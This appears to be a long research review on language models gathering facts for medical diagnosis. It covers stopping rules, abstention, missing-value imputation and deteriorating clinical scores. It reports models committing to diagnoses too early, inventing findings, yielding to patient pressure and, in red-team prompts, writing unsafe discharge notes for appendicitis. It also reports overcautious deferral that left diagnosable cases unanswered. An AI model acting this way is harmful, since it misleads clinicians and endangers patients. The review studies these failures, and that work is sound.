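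Huang and colleagues tested how well models interpret answers, separately from how well they choose questions, by giving several models the same finished list of questions and answers from the game of 20 Questions. The stronger models identified the hidden object more often.

### How much of the gap could a better system close?

No system should be expected to match the hindsight score, because the model that ranks the facts already has access to every result. It never requests a test that turns out normal or information missing from the record. It can also infer the likely diagnosis from the full case and then pick the facts that support it.

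In the Valley fever case, the biopsy ranked first in hindsight and the hiking trip second. Few doctors would begin with a biopsy for a two-month cough, but asking about recent travel takes almost no effort. The gap between foresight and hindsight includes both kinds of missed fact, and Ling's figures do not show how much of it comes from questions that a sensible doctor would have asked.

Better methods can recover some of the loss. REFINE, a method from Long and colleagues, divides the work among four roles. A collector questions the patient and orders tests, an organiser summarises the findings, and a reasoner proposes a diagnosis. A verifier then checks whether the findings fully support it. If not, the verifier lists what is missing and the collector resumes.

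With GPT-5-mini in all four roles, REFINE raised average accuracy from 41% to 51.5%. A simpler method, in which the model finishes its interview, summarises it and diagnoses from the summary, reached 51%. REFINE uncovered more facts (56% against 52%), but for this model the extra facts hardly improved the diagnoses. The most accurate combination, with Qwen2.5-7B asking the questions and GPT-5-mini in the other three roles, reached 58%. Swapping the two models lowered accuracy to 27%.

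When Ling ran REFINE with DeepSeek on 200 EviMed cases, it was right in 38% of them after up to 16 turns, compared with 23.5% for ordinary questioning and 53% for the hindsight reference. After three turns, REFINE had no advantage over ordinary questioning. It did better later because it kept collecting facts, reaching 9.5 per case compared with 5.7 for ordinary questioning, so some of the improvement comes from not stopping too early.

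Hsu and colleagues first trained the model on ideal workups from published case reports, in which every test is available and informative. The model learned the format of a workup, but it got stuck when a real search departed from the ideal path, and its accuracy did not improve.

They then had two stronger models work through 2,896 cases in which some tests were unavailable and some results inconclusive. They selected good examples using networks linking related diseases and tests. They cut off a workup once its leading diagnosis was further from the correct disease than the first guess, and dropped steps in which the diagnosis changed for reasons unrelated to the latest tests. Training on the remaining examples raised II-Medical-8B's accuracy from 51% to 74% on MedR-Bench, a set of clinical cases. In the clinician's blinded review, the share of redundant tests fell from 49% to 18%, and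 the share of appropriate tests rose from 40% to 66.5%.

### Do the models lack medical knowledge?

Ling's design suggests that these failures don't come from a lack of medical knowledge, because DeepSeek had diagnosed all 181 cases correctly from the full information. It could also pick out the useful facts without being given the diagnosis. Human reviewers of 100 of the cases chose the same top fact 89% of the time. However, some of the cases come from public exam questions, so the model may have reproduced answers from its training data.

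The logic puzzles are stronger evidence. They require no medical knowledge, since the prompt contains all the rules, and the models solved them when Huang and colleagues supplied the missing values. But the models had trouble working out what to ask for. In the medical part of the test, giving the models the decision trees word for word raised accuracy substantially but did not eliminate the errors, so lack of knowledge explained only some of them.

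Knowledge also matters in the 130 of the original 320 cases that Ling left out. DeepSeek failed to diagnose these even with full information, so better questions alone would probably not have solved many of them. GPT-5's results on EviMed suggest that stronger diagnostic skills can partly make up for missing facts.

In the 181 cases, the model could recognise the disease once it had the evidence, but deciding what to ask is a different task. DeepSeek could diagnose silicosis from years of silica exposure and the typical changes on a chest scan. But when it knew only that a 60-year-old man had been short of breath for a year, its first three requests did not uncover what work he had done.

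## Does the system know when it has enough information?

If a system doesn't have the breathless 60-year-old's work history, it can name the most likely disease, ask for other information, or refer him to a clinician. A wrong diagnosis could harm him. Another question takes time, and a scan costs money and exposes him to radiation. Referring him takes up a clinician's time and may leave him waiting.

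### A rule for stopping

The expected harm of diagnosing now is the chance that the diagnosis is wrong multiplied by the harm a wrong one would do. The system should diagnose when that figure is below both the cost of deferring and the expected cost of asking first. If it can only diagnose or defer, the rule sets a minimum confidence:

minimum confidence = 1 − (cost of deferring ÷ harm of a wrong diagnosis)

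Suppose a wrong diagnosis does 100 units of harm and deferring to a clinician does 10, including harm from any mistakes the clinician makes. The system should then be at least 90% sure before it diagnoses. At 80%, diagnosing has an expected harm of 20 units, so deferring is better, but asking another question may be better still. Suppose a question has a burden of 1 unit and is equally likely to raise the system's confidence to 95% or lower it to 65%. At 95% it would diagnose, with an expected harm of 5 units, and at 65% it would defer, with an expected harm of 10. The average is 7.5 units, or 8.5 including the question, which is less than the 10 from deferring immediately. If getting the answer took a scan with a burden of 3 units, the total would be 10.5, and deferring immediately would be slightly better.

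The reasoning is the same as for the testing and treatment thresholds, with a clinician as an extra option. It also means the minimum confidence should depend on the diseases involved. If the likely mistake is confusing a strained muscle with acid reflux, which does 20 units of harm, 50% confidence is enough. If the system might miss an aortic dissection, which does 1,000 units of harm, it needs 99%. A single confidence cut-off for every case, like the one in MediQ, ignores this difference.

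### Coverage and error

Coverage is the share of patients for whom the system itself makes the diagnosis, and the error rate is the share of those diagnoses that are wrong. Raising the minimum confidence required for a diagnosis normally lowers both. The table uses 1,000 invented patients and a perfectly calibrated system. Its confidence in its diagnosis is 95% for 400 patients, 80% for 300, 60% for 200 and 40% for 100.

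| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Error rate | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 780 | 220 | 22% | 0 |
| 50% | 90% | 740 | 160 | 18% | 100 |
| 70% | 70% | 620 | 80 | 11% | 300 |
| 90% | 40% | 380 | 20 | 5% | 600 |

Raising the threshold from 70% to 90% prevents 60 wrong diagnoses but also defers 240 cases that the system would have diagnosed correctly. With the costs above, this lowers the total cost from 11,000 units to 8,000. If clinicians are scarce and each deferral costs 30 units, the same change raises the total from 17,000 to 20,000.

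A low error rate can be misleading, because a system that diagnoses one easy patient correctly and defers the other 999 has an error rate of zero. Researchers therefore also report wrong diagnoses as a share of all patients, which is 2% in the bottom row.

Whether deferring more patients reduces errors also depends on calibration. If the system were right 78% of the time in all four groups, whatever confidence it stated, raising the minimum confidence would defer more patients but leave the error rate at 22% among those it diagnosed. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets* (2026) distinguishes a model that assigns too much confidence to a wrong diagnosis from one that gives a diagnosis despite low confidence because its training favours responding. Better calibration would help with the first problem but not the second, which requires training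 the model when to ask for more information or abstain.

### Answering before the evidence is in

*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how soon models commit to an answer. It split 1,035 cases into pieces and showed them to 11 models one piece at a time. In one version, the model saw the multiple-choice question first and was told to wait until it had enough information. It could answer at any point and change its answer later. In the other version, the question came at the end. Both versions gave the same facts in the same order, so any difference in the results came from when the model was free to answer.

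The table gives results for the MedQA cases, in percent. The accuracy figures for the version with the question first exclude cases the model never answered.

| Model | Whole case at once | Question first, first answer | Question first, final answer | Question first, never answered | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 21.7 | 91.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 0.8 | 95.0 |
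| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0 | 61.4 | 88.8 | 0.2 | 86.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 78.3 | 73.1 | 76.4 | 50.3 | 75.6 |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 0.0 | 79.0 |

Med42-v2-70B, a medical model, answered 99.9% of cases after seeing only the question and the options, before it had any facts about the patient. GPT-5-mini did this in 5.9% of cases, but gave more than 55% of its first answers within two turns. Putting the question last restored most of the lost accuracy, so these models could use the evidence when they received it before the question.

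The accuracy columns don't show the diagnoses that models missed by waiting. MedGemma-27B left half the MedQA cases unanswered even after it had seen every fact. When the question came last, it answered nearly all of them and was correct about three-quarters of the time, so it could have diagnosed many of the cases it had left unanswered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best first answers but gave no answer in more than a fifth of cases.

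Models often corrected early mistakes as they received more facts. GPT-5-mini changed a wrong answer to a right one in 20.0% of the MedQA cases and a right answer to a wrong one in only 1.7%. Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model, went from right to wrong more often (16.0% of cases) than from wrong to right (9.6%), so Fang and colleagues' own results don't support their description of strong self-correction in all the models.

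This looks more encouraging than Ling's experiment, in which most wrong diagnoses remained after a new fact was added. But Fang and colleagues eventually showed the models the whole case, and gave them the answer options throughout. A model that gets 95% of complete cases right will almost inevitably change more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong as it sees more of the case. The models also received the rest of the case whether or not they had already answered, whereas a patient who has just received a diagnosis may close the app before giving more information.

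Laboratory results were especially likely to trigger an answer. Fang and colleagues moved the results to different points in ten-turn cases and recorded when GPT-5-mini first answered. It answered immediately in 75% of cases when the results came at turn 2, compared with 14% at turn 5 and 8% at turn 10. The turn-2 rate was 88% for diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from laboratory tests and 45.5% for others, such as skin and nerve diseases, where the immediate answers were wrong more often. The percentages are all consistent with a sample of only 36 cases, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. The pattern resembles the case of the 77-year-old woman, whose doctors settled on a heart problem after a slightly raised troponin result.

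Fang and colleagues recommend leaving the diagnostic question until the end and holding back striking results. A doctor entering a finished case can easily do the first, but a patient usually starts with the question. Nobody should delay an urgent result to stop a model from diagnosing too early. A designer could instead have one component collect the facts and only then have another make a diagnosis.

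### When nothing looks urgent

In ordinary chats, nobody tells the model to wait until it has enough information. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five models on 861 HealthBench conversations and counted how often each gave specific guidance when it should have asked for more information, abstained or sent the user to a doctor. The rate ranged from 21% for GPT-5.4 to 45% for DeepSeek R1.

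The averages combine two kinds of conversation, both missing important details, with very different results. The models answered too readily in 5% to 36% of cases when the user described something that sounded urgent, but in 73% to 96% when nothing sounded dangerous. For example, when one user reported a recurring hand tremor and little else, Grok 3 replied with a detailed list of possible causes and interim advice.

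The models therefore seem to respond more to signs of danger than to missing facts. This partly makes sense under the stopping rule, since a mistake about a mild complaint usually does less harm. But a complaint can sound mild because the patient left out the alarming part, and then only a question would reveal it.

Handler and colleagues also used 191 requests that doctors had written to push models into unsafe answers. One described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and told the model to write discharge notes with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the notes without questioning the plan. Across the 191 requests, the models gave unsafe guidance 59% to 91% of the time. The appendicitis request already included the evidence, though, so the two models failed by following an unsafe instruction rather than by misjudging what information was missing.

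A system prompt that told the models to abstain, ask, escalate or refuse when appropriate lowered the failure rate on the 861 conversations by four to eight percentage points. It did not make them noticeably more hesitant in conversations that already contained enough information. However, language models graded the replies. In the tremor example, the better reply sent the user to a doctor without first asking about possible causes, so the prompt can evidently make models defer more without making them ask better questions.

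### Whether models will decline to answer

Exam questions offer a simpler test of abstention. Researchers delete the correct option, tell the model that it may abstain, and count how often it picks a wrong answer instead. In the version by Handler and colleagues, the five models picked a wrong answer about 70% of the time. The cautious prompt cut this to 48%. For four of the models, it lowered accuracy on intact questions by only one point on average. Grok 3 showed the usual trade-off more clearly. Its wrong picks on MedQA fell from 75% to 29%, but it also answered fewer of the intact questions correctly.

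Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, added an "I abstain" option to multiple-choice questions and described it as a safety decision with consequences for the patient. In some trials they also hid the question. The models still rarely abstained, even when they could see only the possible answers. An exam format may encourage guessing, because almost every exam question in the models' training data had a correct option.

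These tests also measure something slightly different from knowing when information is missing, because the model still has all the facts about the patient and must notice that none of the answers fits. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, came closer to testing for missing information by deleting facts. They had GPT-4.1-mini find and remove the details each question depended on, then tested models on the original and altered questions, with and without an option to abstain.

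Conformal prediction measures uncertainty by turning a model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers. It first uses a sample of questions with known answers to find how much probability the model usually gives the correct one. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of at least 15% on nine questions out of ten. For each new question, the set then includes every option with a probability of 15% or more. Over many similar questions, the set will contain the correct answer about 90% of the time. A set with one answer indicates a confident model, and a large set suggests that the model should abstain. The 90% is an average over questions like those in the sample, so it doesn't guarantee the same rate for an individual patient or an unfamiliar clinic.

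Adding the option to abstain increased uncertainty and abstention far more than removing important facts did. Part of the rise in uncertainty may occur simply because an extra option allows the set to grow larger. The small effect of removing facts is still worrying, because a system that can judge whether it has enough information should respond strongly when important facts are missing.

Larger models did not reliably abstain better, and neither worked examples nor step-by-step reasoning made much difference. But *CLEAR* (2026) tested 17 models and found that reasoning improved abstention in most of them, and by more than it improved accuracy. It also varied the wording of the abstention option, from "None of the Above" to "I don't know" and "I need assistance".

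### Diagnose, ask or defer

An option to abstain does not distinguish a patient who could settle the matter by answering one more question from a patient who needs a doctor. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave models a separate action for each. They took 50 invented patients from DDXPlus, covering 49 diseases, and showed each one with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the recorded evidence. Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra all saw the same 200 snapshots. The test had three steps:

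1. The model read the evidence so far and a list of possible diseases, but not how much evidence remained. It chose to diagnose, ask or defer.
2. If it chose to ask, it saw the questions still open for that patient, without the answers, and picked one.
3. It received the recorded answer and then had to diagnose or defer.

At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 snapshots. Qwen requested more evidence most often, doing so in 80% of snapshots that showed a quarter of the evidence. With all the evidence shown, it still requested more in 50% of snapshots, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. Gemini gave a diagnosis for 92% of patients once it had three-quarters of the evidence, and GPT deferred more often than Gemini.

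When Qwen had all the evidence in the record, its requests for more could not be met, but they may still have been reasonable. The model had no information showing that the record held nothing else, and it had been instructed never to assume a finding it had not seen. A doctor might also want to ask about a fever that a DDXPlus record does not mention.

Yang and Wu then checked whether Qwen asked good questions. For each of its 105 answerable requests, they compared the question it picked with one drawn at random from the same list.

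| After one answer | Question Qwen chose | Random question |
|---|---|---|
| Made a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Made a correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Correct, among diagnoses made | 64.8% | 66.7% |

Qwen's own questions led to 11 more diagnoses, six right and five wrong. The answers seem to have made Qwen readier to diagnose without making its diagnoses more reliable. Even the greater readiness is uncertain, because it was just statistically significant on one test and just short of significance on another. In 24 of the 105 pairs, the randomly drawn question was the same as Qwen's. In the other 81, Qwen's question led to a better outcome than the random one 16 times and a worse outcome 16 times.

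The last comparison was with a version of Qwen that could only diagnose or abstain. It made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones, and abstained 63 times. With the options to ask and defer, Qwen no longer made 14 of the 32 errors, but it also no longer made 43 of the 105 correct diagnoses. It correctly diagnosed 15 cases in which the simpler version had abstained.

| Out of 200 snapshots | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
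|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

The number of wrong diagnoses barely changed, because at least 12 new ones replaced the 14 that disappeared. At face value, the larger choice of actions prevented two errors but left 29 more snapshots without a diagnosis. That would be worthwhile only if an error were about 15 times as bad as a missing diagnosis, and the difference of two errors could easily be due to chance.

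However, the design exaggerates the loss. If Qwen's response at full evidence was a request for more information, the case ended without a diagnosis. This happened in 25 cases, so the rule could explain more than half of the 43 lost diagnoses. A working system would presumably report that nothing more was available and prompt the model again.

The study has other limits. The patients are synthetic, the models could ask only one question, chosen from a list, and only Qwen took part in the last two comparisons. Yang and Wu switched off GPT's reasoning but did not change the corresponding settings for the other two models, which may explain some of the disagreement.

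The hardest limit to remove is that DDXPlus contains the right diagnosis for each patient but not the right action. The study can therefore show that the models behave differently, but not which of them deferred when it should have. To determine the right action, someone would have to assign penalties to errors, questions and deferrals, and those penalties depend on the setting. For example, referring a patient with chest pain to a cardiologist should carry a smaller penalty when the cardiologist is down the corridor than when the patient has to travel from a village at night.

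### Tests that nobody needed

A system that keeps ordering tests because it never reaches its threshold for certainty can also do harm. Suppose doctors use test B from the earlier example, which has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, on 1,000 people who each have a 1% chance of the disease. It finds nine of the ten who are ill and wrongly flags about 50 who are not, so roughly 85% of the positive results are false. Each of those people may face further tests, some with risks of their own. False alarms also become more likely when one patient has many tests. With 20 independent tests of the same specificity, a healthy person has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

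A scan can also reveal a real but harmless abnormality. In *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*, Swan (2026) quotes Dean Ariel, a researcher at the Israeli health provider Clalit, who says needless MRI scans of the back often show a bulging disc that causes no symptoms, leading to worry and treatment.

Ariel and colleagues at Clalit and Ben-Gurion University studied whether chatbots advise against unnecessary tests, and published the results in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. Avi Blizovsky's Hebrew report *Language Models Only Rarely Recommend Unnecessary Tests* (2026) describes how the researchers wrote 225 scenarios based on 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, a campaign in which medical societies list tests and treatments that doctors should usually avoid. In some scenarios, the patient needed no intervention. Matching scenarios added details that justified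 one, so a chatbot could not score well by always advising against intervention.

The six chatbots recommended an unnecessary test or treatment in 5.4% of cases and wrongly advised against a necessary one in 0.6%, according to Swan. The errors clustered where doctors disagree. For low-risk patients, the chatbots recommended needless electrocardiograms in 28.3% of responses. For small thyroid nodules found by chance, they recommended needless ultrasound scans in 42.8%. On the same cases, the rate could range from under 10% with one chatbot to 80% with another.

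These results show that chatbots have learned many of the published warnings about wasteful tests. They are weaker evidence of when a system will stop gathering information during a workup, because the scenarios supplied the relevant facts in advance. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) is less reassuring. It reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended.

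Both findings can be true, because a model may reject a test that a guideline names as wasteful and still add several defensible ones when it writes a whole plan. Cost alone does not show that the extra tests were unnecessary, since some might have caught a disease the physicians would have missed. But a model that isn't penalized for the cost of tests has little incentive to leave them out.

Patients may add to the pressure, because many find an extra test comforting. The Israeli study did not examine what happens when a patient insists. According to Tzur Guetta's Hebrew report *Asking the Chatbot Whether to Get Tested?* (2026), Ariel thinks models have become much better at maintaining their position when they detect a possible danger, but that a user can eventually persuade them to change it.

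## What happens when the information cannot be obtained or is wrong?

A small hospital may have nobody on duty at night who can measure lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when the body's tissues are short of oxygen. A fixed-input model still needs a lactate value. A system that can request information may ask for the result and have to continue without it. If a nurse types in the wrong number, either kind of system may well accept it.

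### When a model lacks a value

Suppose an invented model estimates the risk that a patient will deteriorate from lactate alone:

log-odds of deterioration = −3 + 0.8 × lactate

A lactate of 1 millimole per litre, which is normal, gives a risk of 10%, and a lactate of 4 gives a risk of 55%. If a patient's lactate is really 4 but nobody has measured it, software that fills in the missing value with 1 will report a risk of 10%. A doctor who sees only that figure can't tell that it is based on an assumed lactate value.

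Mean imputation replaces a missing result with the average among patients who had the test. If that average is 2, this model reports 20% for every untested patient. Multiple imputation uses the patient's other measurements to draw several plausible values, then runs the model on each one. Draws of 1, 2 and 4 give risks of 10%, 20% and 55%, which average 28%. The wide spread shows how much the estimate depends on the missing test.

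A missing-value indicator is an extra input that equals 1 when nobody measured the value and 0 otherwise. The model learns from past patients how much to adjust the log-odds when the value is missing. Suppose that adjustment is −1 and the software also fills in a lactate of 1. The log-odds become −3.2, a risk of 4%, compared with 10% for a patient with a normal result. The lower risk makes sense if doctors skip the test in patients who look well.

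Which method is safe depends on why the value is missing. Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Informative Presence*, set out the three mechanisms that statisticians distinguish:

- **Missing completely at random:** the gap has nothing to do with the patient, as when a technician drops a tube of blood.
- **Missing at random:** despite the name, the gap depends on other facts in the record. For example, doctors might order lactate only when the recorded blood pressure is low.
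- **Missing not at random:** the gap is related to the missing value itself. A doctor might skip the test because the patient looks well, without recording that impression, and patients who look well tend to have low lactate.

Multiple imputation works well when values are missing completely at random or at random. When they are missing not at random, it tends to give untested patients values that are too high, because it estimates those values from tested patients, who were sicker. No one can tell from the record alone whether values are missing at random or not at random, since checking would require the missing values.

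### Why ordering a test is a clue

Doctors order many tests because they suspect something, so the order itself partly reflects their judgement. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 272 laboratory tests in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, having had the test was associated with three-year survival, whatever the result and after allowing for age, sex and race. Most of these tests were associated with lower survival, but 22 were associated with higher survival, including cholesterol and other tests that doctors order at routine check-ups.

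The timing of a test predicted survival better than its result did for 118 of the 174 tests where either kind of information helped. Doctors seldom take blood at 4 am unless they are already worried about the patient, and patients with a normal white blood cell count from a 4 am sample were less likely to be alive three years later (85.4%) than those with an abnormally high count from a 4 pm sample (91.4%).

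Sim and colleagues found the same effect in VC-MAES, an early warning score that predicts whether a ward patient will die, have a cardiac arrest or need unplanned intensive care within six hours. They ran it on 6,039 stays at a hospital in Daegu, South Korea, without showing staff the scores. Lactate was missing in more than 80% of stays without such an event, but in 7% of those with one.

When a test result is missing, the score uses the patient's last result or, if there is none, a normal value. The researchers compared this default with two kinds of imputation. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates above one who does not. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

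| Information given to VC-MAES | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Vital signs and age only | 0.896 |
| All recorded results, gaps set to normal | 0.918 |
| All recorded results, gaps filled with values near the average | 0.883 |
| All recorded results, multiple imputation | 0.827 |

Both kinds of imputation did worse than leaving out the laboratory results. Filling gaps with values near the average probably failed because it gave stable, untested patients the results of people whose doctors had been worried enough to test them. These stable patients' average score rose from 7.7 to 10.6 out of 100, while scores for patients who deteriorated barely changed. With the alarm set to catch 80% of deteriorations, the false-alarm rate rose from 14.5% to 21.7%. This happened even though the researchers took separate averages for patients who did and did not deteriorate, which a working system could not do because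 it would not yet know who would deteriorate.

The comparison favours the default because the developers had built the score around it. Several of the researchers also work for AITRICS, the company behind the score. A separate experiment gives cleaner evidence that a doctor's decision to order a test is itself informative. A model that used only vital signs and age had an AUROC of 0.831. Adding whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests, without the results, raised it to 0.849.

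Treating an unmeasured value as normal is reasonable only if staff would have measured it when they suspected a problem. The Daegu hospital formally assesses consciousness only in intensive care, so the researchers entered every ward patient as fully alert. Ward assessments were missing because of hospital routine, not because staff had judged the patients alert, so even a dangerously drowsy patient would be entered as fully alert.

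Good estimates can still help in other settings. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* describes a machine-learning model that estimates intensive-care patients' lab results hour by hour. Predictions of which patients would need dialysis or similar treatment had an AUROC of 0.951 with the model's estimates, compared with 0.923 with the last result carried forward. Intensive-care staff test patients often, so a missing result may indicate less about the doctor's judgement, and the model has more of the patient's other results to work from.

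### When ordering habits change

A model that has learned what a missing test usually means can fail when the reason it is missing changes. Suppose a clinic without a lactate test adopts the invented model with the indicator. The model reduces the log-odds by 1 for every patient, as if a doctor had judged each of them too well to need testing. For the patient whose true lactate is 4, it reports a risk of 4% when the actual risk is 55%. If a hospital instead starts testing everyone, a healthy patient's reported risk rises from 4% to 10%, which may increase the number of alarms even though patients are no sicker.

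A change in paperwork can have the same effect. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records (2025)* gives the example of nurses who write a note only when they find a problem. If managers then require a tick for every routine check, an entry is no longer a warning sign.

Leaving measurement patterns out of the model does not necessarily solve the problem. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, trained models to predict deaths in intensive care from patients admitted on weekdays, then tested them on weekend admissions, when staff order tests differently. A model that also learned when doctors ordered tests, and which ones, was less affected by the change than models without this information. But the weekend is a mild change within one hospital, so this is weak evidence about a move to a clinic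 that cannot run the test at all.

Differences between hospitals are harder to correct. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) predicted deaths in intensive care using records from 82 hospitals. They used conformal prediction to produce sets of outcomes that should contain the true one 90% of the time. They then chose a measurement that some hospitals recorded much more often than others, and set separate thresholds for patients with and without it.

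In all six tests, which included care units within another hospital, this brought coverage closer to the 90% target for the patient group furthest from it, with a median improvement of 1.9 percentage points. When the 82-hospital data were judged one hospital at a time, however, the benefit shrank for all three prediction models and became a loss for one. This was partly because hospitals with too much coverage and hospitals with too little had cancelled each other out in the average. A hospital therefore can't rely on a good average result and has to check its own patients.

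Researchers often don't test for such changes. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* reviewed ten studies of models for children in intensive care and found that none had trained on earlier years and tested on later ones.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems that a large Russian healthcare organisation used in routine care for 18 to 24 months. Nobody altered the models, but all four became less well calibrated. The study measured this with the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low. In a system that predicted deterioration on hospital wards, the slope fell from 1.01 to 0.71. The system's AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.78, so a hospital that tracked the AUROC alone would have noticed the problem late.

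In all four systems, calibration worsened as more inputs went missing, and this link was stronger than the one with changes in patient demographics. On the wards, the missing inputs were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. The study can't show that the gaps caused the decline, since a change in how a ward works could both delay data and alter patients' outcomes. But a hospital can count missing inputs immediately, whereas it may wait weeks to learn whether a prediction was right.

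Sometimes the best response to a missing value is to give no score. Epic's second sepsis model, which 731 hospitals were using in August 2025, screens patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the developer's guidance, it can't produce accurate scores in the first hour without a complete blood count. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases at the four American health systems studied.

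The model's AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 does not cover these patients, who met the criteria for sepsis soonest after arriving. Withholding an unreliable score is safer than displaying it, but staff need another way to find these patients. The share of patients without a usable score also depends on how quickly each hospital can take and run a blood test, so the same software protects more patients in some hospitals than in others.

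### When a request brings nothing back

A system that can request information has more options than a fixed-input model. The table shows six ways it might respond if it requests a lactate result and is told there isn't one.

| Response | What the system does | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Asks again in other words | Wastes time if nobody can answer |
| Switch | Asks about blood pressure and cold skin | The substitutes may be weaker evidence |
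| Assume | Treats the lactate as normal | The user may not notice the assumption |
| Invent | Reports a lactate of 1.2 that nobody measured | A clinician may act on it |
| Answer conditionally | Gives one risk for a normal lactate and another for a high one | The user may not know which applies |
| Defer | Hands the patient to a clinician | No clinician may be available |

Repeating a request makes sense when someone has the answer but has not given it. In Ling's experiment, rewording a request after an empty reply worked more often than changing to another kind of request. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) tested persistence with simulated patients who concealed facts. Five recent language models could ask questions for up to 20 turns in each of 85 cases, and concealment lowered their accuracy by an average of 9.9 percentage points.

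When simulated patients both concealed facts and tried to control the conversation, models that normally asked questions for 17 or 18 turns uncovered 12 to 14 percentage points less of the relevant information than usual, while those that normally took 9 to 11 turns uncovered 16 to 18 points less. Asking more questions did not clearly protect the diagnosis, though. When patients only concealed facts, accuracy fell by 12 points for DeepSeek V3.2, one of the models that asked questions for longer, and by nine points for Claude Opus 4.6, which asked far fewer. All these patients knew the answers, but questioning cannot recover a test result from a patient who never had the test.

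Vague or rambling replies did not significantly reduce accuracy, and rambling patients revealed slightly more of the relevant facts than cooperative ones. *VeriSim (2026)* found a larger effect when it combined several kinds of poor communication. The accuracy of Qwen-2.5-72B, a model from 2024, fell from 84.5% to 69.2%, and its conversations took about a third more turns. The model's age may explain part of the difference. The combination of problems may also contribute, because a patient who rambles but mentions everything is easier to diagnose than one who also leaves things out.

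An invented finding is more dangerous than a stated assumption, even though both can produce the same wrong number. If a system writes "lactate not available, assumed normal", a doctor can object. If it writes "lactate 1.2", the next doctor may treat the number as a real result and cancel the test that would have shown it was wrong.

Few studies directly measure how often diagnostic systems invent findings. The nearest evidence comes from language models that play patients. Reviewers found invented symptoms or conflicts with the case record in 6.7% of VeriSim's conversations. MediQ's simulated patient also often strayed from the record when it could reply freely. These results show that language models readily fill gaps when playing someone who ought to know the answer, but not how often a model in the doctor's role would do so. Some benchmarks make the problem harder to study because the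 simulator itself makes up a result when the record lacks one.

A conditional answer makes clear that information is missing and can show whether it matters. Suppose the patient's lactate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 4, so the invented model's risk estimate ranges from 10% to 55%. If doctors would treat anyone with a risk above 5%, they should treat this patient whatever the lactate is. If they would treat only above 30%, the decision depends on the test. The system can then report that a lactate above about 2.7 would call for treatment, and the clinic can decide whether to send the patient somewhere that can measure it.

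This would be especially useful in low-resource clinics, but evidence from such places is even scarcer than evidence on invented findings. Hsu and colleagues made some tests unavailable in their training cases, which prepares a model for an occasional broken scanner. In a village clinic, the same tests are missing for every patient, so a system could receive a list of available tests and plan around it from the start. For tests not on the list, it should count the journey, the fare and the delay as part of the burden. Without that information, even a model with excellent medical knowledge may keep recommending a CT scan that the patient can't have.

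Language models seldom defer without an explicit rule. *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications*, the protocol for a trial in patients recovering from heart bypass surgery, includes such a rule. If certain important values are missing, such as how well the heart pumps or whether the patient has had a stroke, the system will not estimate them. It will issue an "incomplete data advisory", lower its stated confidence and prompt a clinician to review the case. The protocol describes a plan, so it is not evidence that clinicians will respond to the advisory. A system that can ask for information also needs a signal when no more is available, and Qwen had no such signal in the test by Yang and Wu.

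### When the answer is false

A false value is harder to detect than a missing one because it leaves no gap. If a nurse enters a patient's lactate as 0.4 instead of 4, a hypothetical model might calculate a risk of 6%. Imputation methods and missing-value indicators won't help because they only address empty fields.

In theory, a system can allow for unreliable answers by giving them less weight. Suppose a symptom occurs in 90% of people with a disease and 5% of people without it, the same figures as for test B in the earlier example. If patients always tell the truth, a yes has a likelihood ratio of 18 and raises a 20% probability of disease to 82%. Now suppose one patient in ten gives the opposite of the true answer. People with the disease then answer yes 82% of the time, and people without it 14% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to 5.9, and a yes raises the probability only to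 59%. A system that takes every answer at face value would still estimate 82%, which is much too high.

Luo and colleagues compared the effects of false and concealed facts. They scripted each case so that the false symptoms suggested a plausible alternative diagnosis. For example, a patient whose dizziness had a harmless inner-ear cause might report slurred speech and blurred vision, which point to a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses.

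| Model | Cooperative patient | Patient conceals facts | Patient invents symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6 | 76.5 | 60.0 |
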